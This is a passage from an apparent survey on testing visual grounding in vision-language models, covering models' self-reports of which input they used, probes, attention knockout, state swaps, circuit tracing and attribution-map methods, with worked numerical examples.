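A model can also report whether it relied on the picture or the text, and a researcher can check by removing one of them. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models chose a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. They also stated which genres they would have chosen from each input alone, and the researchers then ran them on the poster and the summary separately. The table shows which input was enough to reproduce the answer the models gave when they had both.

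| Input that gives the same genres alone | According to the models | In the actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models overstated how often the summary alone was enough and understated how often they needed both the summary and the poster. They were no better at predicting the effect of an input they had not yet received. Given only the poster or only the summary, they typically predicted that the other would change their answer for 9.6% of films, but it did so for 70.1%. The test counted any difference in the set of genres as a change, but the figure was still 62.9% under a looser rule.

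Models seldom reported that their evidence was insufficient. When they did in the film task, adding the missing input changed the answer 77.6% of the time, little better than the 70.1% for films in general.

The reports were more accurate in a smaller test, with 55 questions about driving scenes photographed by six cameras. Javadov and colleagues split the six views into two sets, only one of which contained the evidence for the answer. When a model named one set as decisive, it was the right set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when one set was decisive in the actual runs. So models can be good at reporting where the evidence is, but as with a box around the bananas, an accurate report doesn't establish that the answer depended on that evidence.

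People are also unreliable about their own rules. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, 173 people stated how much of a drawing must be coloured before they would call the object that colour. Those asked at the start gave an average of 60%, but they started using the colour's name at about 33%. When about half of an object was coloured, people followed their stated rule about 30% of the time. The paper concludes that people do follow their rules but overestimate how much colour they see. But its figure of over 80% agreement uses thresholds calculated from people's own choices, which makes agreement much easier to achieve.

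People and models differ more clearly in what affects their errors. People applied the same standard to abstract shapes and to objects with a usual colour. Models broke their stated rules more often for the objects, and GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases. GPT-5-mini could estimate the coloured area accurately, so misjudging the amount of colour is unlikely to be the reason. Models also stated higher thresholds when more of the object was coloured, which suggests that they fitted the rule to the picture.

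### What the accounts are good for

An explanation is useful to a reader who cannot see the picture if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it doesn't describe what caused those answers. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to break each explanation into yes/no questions about the picture, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and GPT-4o to answer them from the picture. A second score measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives.

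Participants read answers and explanations without seeing the pictures, and judged whether each answer was correct. Showing them the product of the two scores improved their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This is useful to blind users, for example, but an explanation could score well by listing true details that did not influence the answer.

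A model's account is most useful to researchers as a suggestion of what to test. If a model puts a box around the bananas and cites their green skins, an obvious next experiment is to repaint the skins, which requires no access to the model's internals. Crops are harder to test on commercial systems. Wang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o3, for instance, because outsiders cannot replace the crops it receives. Researchers also have to choose the control regions themselves, because if the word came from the leaves, the model's account may not mention them.

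## Interventions inside the model

Most of the tests so far change what a model receives or examine what it writes. With an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also record and change the vectors inside it while it runs. They can then find out where information about the bananas' colour goes and at what point it affects the word. Outsiders cannot do this with most commercial systems, so nearly all the evidence below comes from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may work differently.

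### Reading information out

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a model registers the colour of bananas, a researcher could run it on many photographs of green and yellow bananas, save the vector h at a chosen layer and position each time, and fit the weights w and b in

p(green | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

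If the probe then gets the colour right for new photographs, the information is present at that point in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Even if the probe w can read a fact about the image from the activations h, the model may not use that fact. The researcher fitted w using the right answers, and the model's later layers may not combine the entries of h in a similar way. Similarly, light from the gorilla reached the retinas of the radiologists who missed it, and an engineer with access to those retinas could presumably have detected the gorilla.

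Researchers have found several cases in which models fail a visual task even though their internal vectors hold the information needed to solve it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested simple geometry, such as whether two circles overlap and how often two lines cross. Models of the time did badly, yet linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models solved both tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models failed to judge the slant of a surface from its texture, although a probe on the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted one measure of slant almost perfectly (R² = 0.988) and another fairly well (0.828). *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests one reason for such gaps. Models matched things across pictures much better when those things had familiar names, even though their internal vectors also held the information needed to match nameless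 things.

*Mirage Probes* uses probes to look for answers that a model would have given without the image. The researchers ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B with and without each image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it replied that it couldn't tell. They trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal vectors. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they rephrased each question four times and kept pairs of wordings that led to different labels for the same image.

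On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, linear probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time, so the probes detected something beyond the wording. On MMMU-Pro the gap for Qwen was small, with 58% for the probe and 55% for the classifier. Accuracy on VQA-RAD rose to 97% and 96% when a probe received the difference between the vectors with and without the image. But the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so this probe may partly be recovering the labelling rule.

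A mirage-like label doesn't show that the model ignored the image. A model can get "yellow" from a photograph of ripe bananas even if it would have guessed "yellow" without the photograph.

The researchers hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the question's wording is enough for the model to answer. In the other, the model forms something like a false image internally. They measured how much a question raised the log probability of the correct answer compared with the prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the model produced mirages even though the wording didn't help. This fits the hypothesis but is only a correlation, and the researchers accept that testing it would require changing the model's internal states.

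### Blocking attention and swapping states

In attention knockout, researchers stop chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions. Attention weights are computed from the exponentials of scores, so adding minus infinity to a score makes its weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1. The block doesn't change anything the model computed before it, including any image content already present at the question's positions.

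Osaka and colleagues measure the effect as

knockout loss = accuracy without the block − accuracy with the block

If blocking connections in the model lowers its accuracy from 87% to 81%, the loss is 6 percentage points. A positive loss shows that those connections helped the model answer correctly in that experiment.

The other main tool is a state swap, also known as patching. The researcher runs the model with the same question on two pictures, such as a photograph of green bananas and a copy with yellow ones, and inserts vectors from the second run (the donor) into the first. If the answer moves from "green" to "yellow", the inserted vectors carried the colour and the model used it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, express the size of the move as a fraction of the largest one expected:

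restoration score = [p(yellow | green photograph with swap) − p(yellow | green photograph)] / [p(yellow | yellow photograph) − p(yellow | green photograph)]

Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 0.05 for the green photograph, 0.85 for the yellow one and 0.65 after the swap. The swap raises the probability by 0.60, and the two photographs differ by 0.80, so the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. A swap is more informative than a drop in accuracy because it should produce a particular new answer, while almost any damage to a model can make it less accurate.

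### When the model needs the image

Osaka and colleagues used both tools on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. Their counting experiment, described earlier, showed that direct answers depend on the image while the model processes the question. That dependence ended at about layer 44 for synthetic scenes and about layer 24 for photographs, so by those layers the question's token positions seem to contain the image information needed for the answer.

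Step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the answer's tokens could not attend to the image. On 50 synthetic scenes, blocking attention to the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 points, depending on the technical settings of the run. Starting the block after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss seen when it started after the first token, but starting it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss. On photographs, the loss had already faded when the block started after 32 tokens. The loss disappeared when the model was still instructed to reason but had to begin with its final answer, so the instruction alone was not enough to produce it.

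Counting tokens is a crude way to follow a model's progress, because one answer may list the colours first and another may begin with the layout. Osaka and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they knew which facts the answer required. Each scene has four quadrants. The model first identifies the quadrant that contains, for example, the only red triangle, and then counts the blue objects in that quadrant. The correct first answer, "lower right", gives none of the colours needed for the second. They timed the block separately for each answer, placing it either just before the model wrote the first needed colour or after the text contained enough to determine the count.

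| Could the question's positions attend to the image? | Knockout loss before the model wrote the colours | Knockout loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 points | 0.0 points |
| No | 29.0 points | 1.4 points |

Text that the researchers supplied had a similar effect. If the first reply also listed the objects in the quadrant by colour and shape, the loss stayed near zero wherever the block began. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not prevent the loss. The facts in the added text, rather than its length, let the model do without the image.

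The loss before the colours appear could still be due to disruption rather than missing information. To check, Osaka and colleagues left the model's access to the image open and replaced the stored image states with those of a donor picture, keeping all the states at text positions unchanged. The objects in the relevant quadrant of the donor had different colours, which changed the correct count. Before the model had written the colours, the swap made it give the donor's count more often. The researchers observed no such increase once the text contained enough to determine the count.

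Two controls support this reading. Swapping in states from the same picture left every token of the answer unchanged in all 59 cases checked. Recolouring an object in a different quadrant lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6). The answers therefore followed the colours in the relevant part of the scene, which is good evidence of both counterfactual dependence and specificity.

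The experiment does not show that writing the colours down made the model stop depending on the image, because by then the model had also done more computation and may already have reached a count. The before-and-after comparison comes from one model and synthetic scenes, and the researchers developed their rule for locating the two stages using answers about those same scenes.

Another of their experiments shows that the model takes in information from the image that its visible text doesn't record. The researchers had the model reprocess the first 64 tokens of an answer, once with the question's positions able to attend to the image and once without, and then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. Although the text up to that point was identical, accuracy fell by 6 points when the question's positions had access to the image and by 14 when they didn't. When the 64 tokens came from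 answers the model had originally written without that access, the drops were 16 and 36 points. A second model, InternVL3-14B, also lost more accuracy when its question positions had been cut off from the image, but only if the image was blocked from the start of the answer.

A model may take the information that determines a word from the image before it reaches the position that outputs the word, much as speakers looked at the scooter well before they named it. Researchers applying the timing standard therefore have to search earlier positions and lower layers, not just that output position.

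A model may need part of an image several turns after first seeing it. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a red mug and a clock. If the first question is about what is on the table, the model may attend mostly to the mug, but a later question about the time depends on the clock. Chen and colleagues divided pictures into 16 regions and measured how much worse Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted later answers when it could no longer attend to a given region. Across 200 dialogues, the average correlation between this measure and the attention a region had received during the first question was −0.10, so low attention at first did not indicate that the model could do without the region later. They also found that the text of earlier replies could replace the image when it stated the fact in question, but not reliably otherwise.

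### Why zero loss does not mean zero use

Osaka and colleagues caution that a knockout loss of zero does not show that the image information was absent or unused. Some answers may improve while others get worse, leaving the average unchanged. The model may also have a second route to the same information, and Salazar and colleagues found that such a route can replace the first almost completely.

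The experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three kinds of question: what an object is, how one object is placed relative to another, and where an object is in the picture. One experiment replaced the states at the question's positions in every layer with states from a picture that had a different answer. It left the image tokens unchanged, so the question's positions supported one answer and the image tokens another. Separate experiments used knockout. The table gives the results for photographs.

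| Type of question | Answers that followed the swapped question states | Change in accuracy when the last position cannot attend to the image | Change in accuracy when the question's positions cannot attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the object is | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Position relative to another object | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

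When the model named an object, about 97% of its answers followed the image tokens, so the last position was evidently getting the object's identity directly from them. Yet with that route blocked, accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or about two answers out of 146. The question's positions also held the object's identity, and the model could use that copy instead. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model random noise as its image and inserting the states at the question's positions from a run on the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly 82% of the time.

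A knockout therefore tests whether a model can do without a route, while a swap tests which route its answer follows. The swap is not conclusive either, because it makes the question's positions and the image tokens disagree, when in ordinary use they agree. The model probably follows the source it usually relies on, but it may not. The result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's positions to name objects.

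### The picture against the prior

A picture of a green banana conflicts with the language prior that bananas are yellow. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tracked this kind of conflict from layer to layer, using recoloured objects such as a blue strawberry. They took the vector from a middle layer and passed it directly to the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities. This technique, called early decoding, gives a rough estimate of which word is most probable at that layer.

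When the question was "What color are most strawberries?", the usual colour gained probability in the middle and later layers, but the colour in the picture often became more probable in the last few, so the picture was influencing the answer to a question about strawberries in general. Accuracy on these general questions was 84% to 87% with ordinary pictures and 38% to 47% with recoloured ones. When the question was about "this" strawberry, the pictured colour was already more probable than the usual one in the middle layers.

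Golovanevsky and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's vectors for "this" questions and "most" questions. Adding that difference at the last position changed 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one. The added vector is therefore enough to redirect the answer, but its effect may not resemble anything the model does by itself.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for the parts of the model that determine whether its answer follows the picture or its prior knowledge. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with separate queries, keys and values. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 1,024 heads in total. The researchers gave it strange pictures, each with a sentence to complete. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the model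 gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%.

Decoding the output of each attention head identified the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured one. At the position that outputs the word, the heads favouring the pictured word gave 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for those favouring the usual word.

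The researchers then reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. With these changes, the model preferred the usual word in 74% of 436 cases, up from 27%. The opposite adjustment lowered the figure to 16%, and adjusting 100 random heads had little effect. The two groups therefore influence whether the model follows its prior or the picture, but the experiment doesn't show how much each group contributes because it changed both at once.

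This does not show that "sun" came from the sun in the picture. Ortu and colleagues got closer by zeroing the image tokens that the picture-favouring heads attended to most. Zeroing the top 10% to 30% of image tokens made the model prefer the usual word much more often, levelling off at around 80% of cases. Zeroing the same number of random tokens changed little.

They also conclude that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts, because suppressing the heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. But here too, the heads may normally contribute to those answers, with other heads making up for them when they are suppressed.

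At the last position, in late layers, the picture-favouring heads draw on the image tokens. Osaka and colleagues found that blocking the answer's positions from the image made no difference when their model answered counting questions directly, without reasoning first. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the models and tasks were different, and Salazar and colleagues found that the route varies with the task. Researchers who want to know when a model connected "green" to the bananas in the picture will probably have to test that model on that question.

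### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing aims to map the path from image to word without the guess about where to intervene that knockouts and swaps require. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first method for doing this in a vision-language model, using the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

Besides attention, each layer contains a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Its units tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues trained a substitute for each of these networks, called a transcoder. It produces nearly the same output from a much larger set of units, called features, of which only 48 can be active at once:

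features = the 48 largest entries of ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with the rest set to 0

output = W₂ · features + b₂

Here x is the vector that enters the network, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Because so few features are active at a time, each one tends to respond to something recognisable. Researchers identify what a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The next step is to measure how the features affect one another for one picture and one prompt. Yang and colleagues fix the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts of the model at the values they had in that run. The rest of the calculation is linear, so the influences on any feature or output word add up:

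contribution of feature s to target t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for green fruit has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 towards the word "green", it contributes 1.2 to that word's score. Researchers join the largest contributions into a graph that runs from the image tokens to the word, then group related features to make it readable. They test the graph by changing a feature's activation and checking whether the output changes as expected.

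Such a graph is a detailed hypothesis about how the model produced a word. The transcoders do not copy the original networks exactly, so part of each graph is unexplained error. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot show why a position attended to the bananas rather than the leaves, which is often the main question about grounding. Yang and colleagues also relied on heat maps of the encoder's attention to interpret features on image tokens. They tested the circuits on the model with the transcoders installed, so the original model might respond differently, and they judged the changes by inspection.

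In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used transcoders in the same model to score how much each image patch contributed to particular caption words. Removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowered a word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, a related tool that breaks down a network's output without modelling how the network computes it.

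A control experiment paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. Removing the top ten patches then changed almost nothing. This is a weak test of the method, because if the answer doesn't depend on the photograph, removing any ten patches should make no difference. The traced graphs are better evidence, since they contained very few connections from the image tokens to the answer.

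Damianos and colleagues also tried to recognise false answers from the shape of their graphs. They used 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and calculated five properties of each graph, such as the length of its paths and how concentrated the activity was in a few features. A classifier based on these properties scored 0.68, where 0.5 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. Random guesses happened to score 0.55 on this small sample, so the signal is modest and not yet reliable enough to determine whether a given "green" is grounded.

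### How the link forms during training

The experiments so far examine finished models. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch to observe how a link between words and scenes develops. Their first models were trained without images, on transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes about what is happening in the scene. Wu and colleagues gave every word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a note was connected to "book" in speech.

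In the test, a note about a child asking for a new book came before the spoken words "I love this". The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken "book", which is −log p and is higher for less expected words. They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured it again:

grounding information gain = average of (surprisal after the "toy" note − surprisal after the "book" note)

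The average covers 100 target nouns, each tested in ten contexts with the other 99 nouns as replacements. A positive gain means that the spoken word depends on the matching note. The gain measures this counterfactual dependence by changing one word in the scene.

The gain grew during training. At first, how often a word's two tokens had appeared near each other predicted its gain increasingly well. Later this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence alone cannot explain what the models learned. LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, showed almost no gain.

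After 20,000 training steps, the 12-layer models had about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, that passed information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Switching them off raised the word's average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the word's typical probability fell by more than half. Wu and colleagues had chosen these heads partly for their influence on the prediction, so some effect was expected. But switching off heads of another type, chosen in a similar way, did not raise surprisal.

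The researchers repeated the study with photographs and dialogues about them. The image encoder had been trained only on images, so its tokens could not carry any knowledge of language. To create the mismatched condition, they used an image generator to repaint the region containing the named object. The gain from a matching image was somewhat smaller than before but again increased during training. After 300,000 steps, switching off about 13 attention heads that drew mainly on the object's patches raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40. Switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

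Wu and colleagues present these results as symbol grounding in Harnad's sense, because the link between word and scene is causal. They accept that the experiments without images can also be seen as linking one symbol to another, since the notes are made of words too. That objection doesn't apply to the experiments with photographs, but a causal link to pixels would not satisfy critics who think that meaning requires experience or intentions. It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to full-size models. Wu and colleagues found many heads with a similar attention pattern in LLaVA-1.5, but they have not yet systematically tested the effect of switching them off.

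## How attribution maps are made

A researcher makes an attribution map for one output word, such as "green" in the caption about the cat on the banana tree. The researcher keeps the caption fixed, scores each region of the image and overlays the scores on the image as colours. Most methods get the scores from a run on the unaltered image, but some change the image and run the model again.

Many methods rescale each map's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A map for "the" therefore has a brightest spot, just like a map for "green". The colours show how regions compare for one word, but they don't show how much the word depended on the image.

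### Attention weights

The simplest map shows how much attention the model paid to each image token. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such maps as a common diagnostic. One version averages the weights over all layers and heads:

map(p) = (1 / LH) · Σₗ Σₕ weight(t, p) in layer l, head h

Here p is an image token, t is the position that outputs the word, L is the number of layers, and H is the number of heads per layer. In a model with 1,024 heads in total and 576 image tokens, this average reduces 589,824 weights to 576 scores, one per image token.

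Visualisation tools let users look at the weights before averaging. *VL-InterpreT* (2022) stores a weight for every pair of tokens in every layer and head. *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), a similar tool for newer models, shows one layer and head at a time, averaging the weights over the words the user selects.

The choice of attention head affects the map. According to *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a few heads in the middle and late layers are responsible for much of the flow of image information to the text. Averaging over all heads mixes these with many others. They are also hard to identify, because switching heads off one at a time was not enough to find them.

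It is easy to take attention from the wrong position. The model outputs "green" from the previous token's position, so attention from the position of "green" itself is computed too late to affect the word.

Even the right weight leaves out what the model took from the patch. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, multiply each weight by the effect of the patch's value vector on the word's score, the number that the model converts into a probability:

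contribution(p) = Σₗ Σₕ weight(t, p) · effect of p's value vector on the score for "green"

Gong and colleagues set negative contributions to zero. Their method needs no extra runs, since the model has already computed the weights and value vectors. It measures only the contributions that pass directly from the image tokens to the position that outputs the word. They accept that other methods may be more accurate, but cite earlier work that found indirect contributions to be minor. The counting experiment by Osaka and colleagues showed that indirect contributions are not minor in every task.

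Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, include the indirect routes. They first estimate how much each token contributes to each later one, which gives a matrix W, and then add up routes of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to longer routes. Suppose γ is 1, and the bananas contribute 0.1 directly to "green" and 0.5 to the earlier word "unripe", which contributes 0.6 to "green". The total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, most of which comes through "unripe". In one of the paper's examples, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct contribution and 2nd when all routes are counted. The total is an approximation. Because W averages over layers, the sum includes routes through the question that lead from a late layer back to an early one, which is impossible in the model.

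These methods observe the computation without changing it. LVLM-Interpret includes another such method, which looks for a small set of image tokens whose removal would change a given word in the model's output, such as "yellow" in "The man's shirt is yellow". The method infers this set from attention weights in the last layer and never removes the tokens, so its result is an untested prediction.

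### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the word's score would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Software calculates the gradients for all the numbers together by working backwards from the score through the layers, which is called a backward pass. A common map multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for each patch:

map(p) = ReLU(Σ_c a_pc · ∂score/∂a_pc)

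Here a_pc is entry c of the vector for patch p, and ReLU again turns negative values into zero. This is the basic form of Grad-CAM, as explained in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024). Grad-CAM extends the class activation map, a method for image classifiers that uses the network's weights for a category where Grad-CAM uses gradients. LLaVA-CAM adapts a later variant of Grad-CAM to the word probabilities of vision-language models.

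A gradient can be zero for a patch that affects the model's score. Suppose the score for "green" is 2x − x², where x goes from 0 for a black patch to 1 for the patch as photographed. The patch raises the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient, 2 − 2x, is zero at x = 1, so the map shows nothing at that patch.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over N steps between an uninformative reference r, such as a black image, and the actual input a:

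attribution(i) = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (1/N) · Σₙ ∂score/∂xᵢ, calculated at x = r + (n/N)(a − r)

With 50 steps, the patch in the example gets 0.98, and this value approaches 1 as N grows. The attributions for all parts of the input add up to the difference between the score for the picture and the score for the reference. Each attribution is therefore a part's share of that difference, and it depends on the reference chosen. If the reference and the cat are both black, aᵢ − rᵢ is zero for the cat's pixels, so they get zero attribution for "cat" however much they mattered.

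Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, calculate gradients for the attention weights instead. They use early decoding to get a score for the word at each layer, then find how that score would respond to slightly more attention from the last position to each patch:

map(p) = Σₗ Σₕ wₗₕ · ∂scoreₗ/∂weight(t, p)

The factor wₗₕ is the head's largest gradient for any image token minus its largest for any text token, or zero if the difference is negative. It is meant to remove heads that deal mainly with text. The formula does not include the attention weight, so a patch can score highly even if its attention weight is close to zero. Like the direct contributions of Gong and colleagues, the map leaves out information that reached the word through the question.

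Gradient methods can produce a separate map for each word. Most work without changing the input, because a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change without making it. Integrated gradients runs the model on altered inputs, but only to compute more gradients.

### Integrated Jacobians

CLIP converts an image a and a caption b into vectors g(a) and h(b), and measures their similarity as a single number, the dot product f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b). Integrated gradients can divide this number among the image's patches or among the caption's words, but cannot show which patch goes with which word.

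Moeller and colleagues developed Integrated Jacobians for this purpose. They start from a difference of differences:

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The references r_a and r_b are a black image and a caption made of meaningless filler tokens. Like the specificity measure for "green" and "cat", the subtraction removes what either input contributes regardless of the other. They then calculate a Jacobian for each encoder, which is a table of gradients with one entry for each pair of output and input numbers. After averaging each Jacobian over 50 steps from the reference to the actual input, they combine the two:

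A_ij = Σₖ (a − r_a)ᵢ · Jᵃₖᵢ · Jᵇₖⱼ · (b − r_b)ⱼ

Here i indexes the numbers in the image input, j indexes those in the caption input, and k indexes the entries of the output vectors. Adding up the results gives one score for each pair of patch and word, so a researcher can extract a map for "green" or list the words most strongly linked to the bananas. The scores sum to the difference above, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps. If the references match nothing, that difference is close to the similarity itself.

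A negative score means that the pair made the caption and image less similar. Moeller and colleagues found that, in photographs with two captioned objects, the score between an object and its own name was positive 97.1% of the time, while the score between an object and the other object's name was negative 65.6% of the time. Shankar and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, so their maps don't distinguish a patch that conflicts with the word from one that is irrelevant to it. A complete run took them 2 to 10 minutes, depending on the size of the CLIP model.

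The derivation works only if the two encoders process their inputs separately. A vision-language model mixes image and text across its layers, so the formula does not apply to it. CLIP doesn't generate captions, so its map for "green" shows what in the image matched the word, not why a model produced it.

### Activation read-outs

The calculation that turns the vector at the last position into word scores also works on the vectors at the image tokens, although the model never outputs a word there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use it to make a map for each word:

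map(p) = ReLU(vector at p · output weights for "green")

The number measures how high the model would score "green" if it had to output a word from that position. This is the counterpart of a class activation map, with a word in place of a category.

Image tokens usually cannot attend to the text after them, so the map at this stage is the same whether "green" describes the bananas or the leaves. As with a probe, a high score shows that information is present, not that the model used it. If the vectors come from the last layer, nothing later in the model uses them.

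Li and colleagues found that maps for related words often overlap. Their map for "fork", for example, also highlighted areas linked to "plate", which came earlier in the caption. They therefore subtract a context map:

refined map(p) = ReLU(filter(map(p) − s · context(p)))

The context map averages the maps for earlier words in the prompt and caption, giving more weight to words more closely related to the chosen one. The factor s makes the two maps match as closely as possible before subtraction, and the filter removes isolated spots. Li and colleagues call this "estimated causal inference", but it does not change the model's input or internals. The subtraction could also remove real evidence. If the model based both "unripe" and "green" on the bananas, subtracting the map for "unripe" may weaken the bananas in the map for "green".

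The maps can also look patchy, because each image token contains information from the regions around it. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) average maps from several versions of the picture, in which the grid divides objects at different places. This makes the map less dependent on where the grid falls, but doesn't change what the scores mean.

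### Searching with altered pictures

Perturbation methods look for the regions that change the word's probability when they disappear. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapt a method called iGOS++, which combines perturbation with gradients. It looks for a mask m that sets how much to blur each pixel, so as to minimise

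score(picture with m blurred) − score(blurred picture with m restored) + penalty(m)

One way to make an attribution map is to search for a mask over the image. Blurring the area under a good mask lowers the model's score, while blurring everything else raises it. Software uses gradients to adjust the mask step by step, with a penalty that favours small, smooth masks.

Xing and colleagues usually make one map for a whole answer, but use only the words that depend most on the picture. For each word, they calculate

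log p(word | picture, earlier words) − log p(word | blurred picture, earlier words)

and keep words above a threshold. When LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci as a painter, blurring the picture hardly affected the later parts of the name, because they follow from its beginning.

Chen and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. Their method, EAGLE, divides the picture into at most 64 regions along visible edges and scores a set of regions S with two probabilities:

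F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + [1 − p(word | everything except S visible)]

The first term measures whether S is sufficient for the model to produce the word, and the second measures whether S is necessary. Testing only for necessity would miss both the bananas and the leaves if either were enough for the model to say "green".

The search starts with the region that has the highest F and repeatedly adds the one that raises F most, until it has ordered all the regions. For 64 regions, this takes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 evaluations of F. The first region gets the highest score on the map, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the change in F from adding it.

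The same ordering gives an index of how much the word relied on the image rather than the language prior. Chen and colleagues reveal the regions one at a time and calculate

I = Σᵣ [p(word | first r regions) − lowest such probability]

If the word is equally probable however much of the picture is visible, the index I is zero. The index includes partly visible pictures because the probability may rise and then fall as regions appear, which comparing only the full picture with no picture could miss. The algorithm in the paper's supplement instead subtracts each probability from the highest one. The two versions can rank words in opposite orders, so anyone using the index needs to check which one the software calculates.

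### Four patches

Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show green bananas, leaves, a cat and sky. The model has one layer with one attention head, and gives "green" a probability of 0.85. That probability falls to 0.15 when both the bananas and the leaves are hidden, and the cat and the sky never affect it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of value vector on score | Weight × effect | p("green"), only this patch visible | p("green"), this patch hidden |
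|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.06 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Leaves | 0.09 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.03 | −2 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Sky | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

An attention map would be brightest at the sky and rank the bananas third. EAGLE would rank the bananas first, with F = 0.80 + (1 − 0.45) = 1.35, followed by the leaves at 0.65 and the cat and the sky at 0.30 each. The attention weights are correct, but the sky's value vector hardly changes the score for "green".

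Multiplying the weight by the effect also ranks the bananas first, but it might not in a model with more layers. If the colour had reached the word mostly through the question, the last position might give the bananas a weight of only 0.01. Their direct contribution would then be 0.20, less than the leaves' contribution, even if hiding each patch had the same effect as before.

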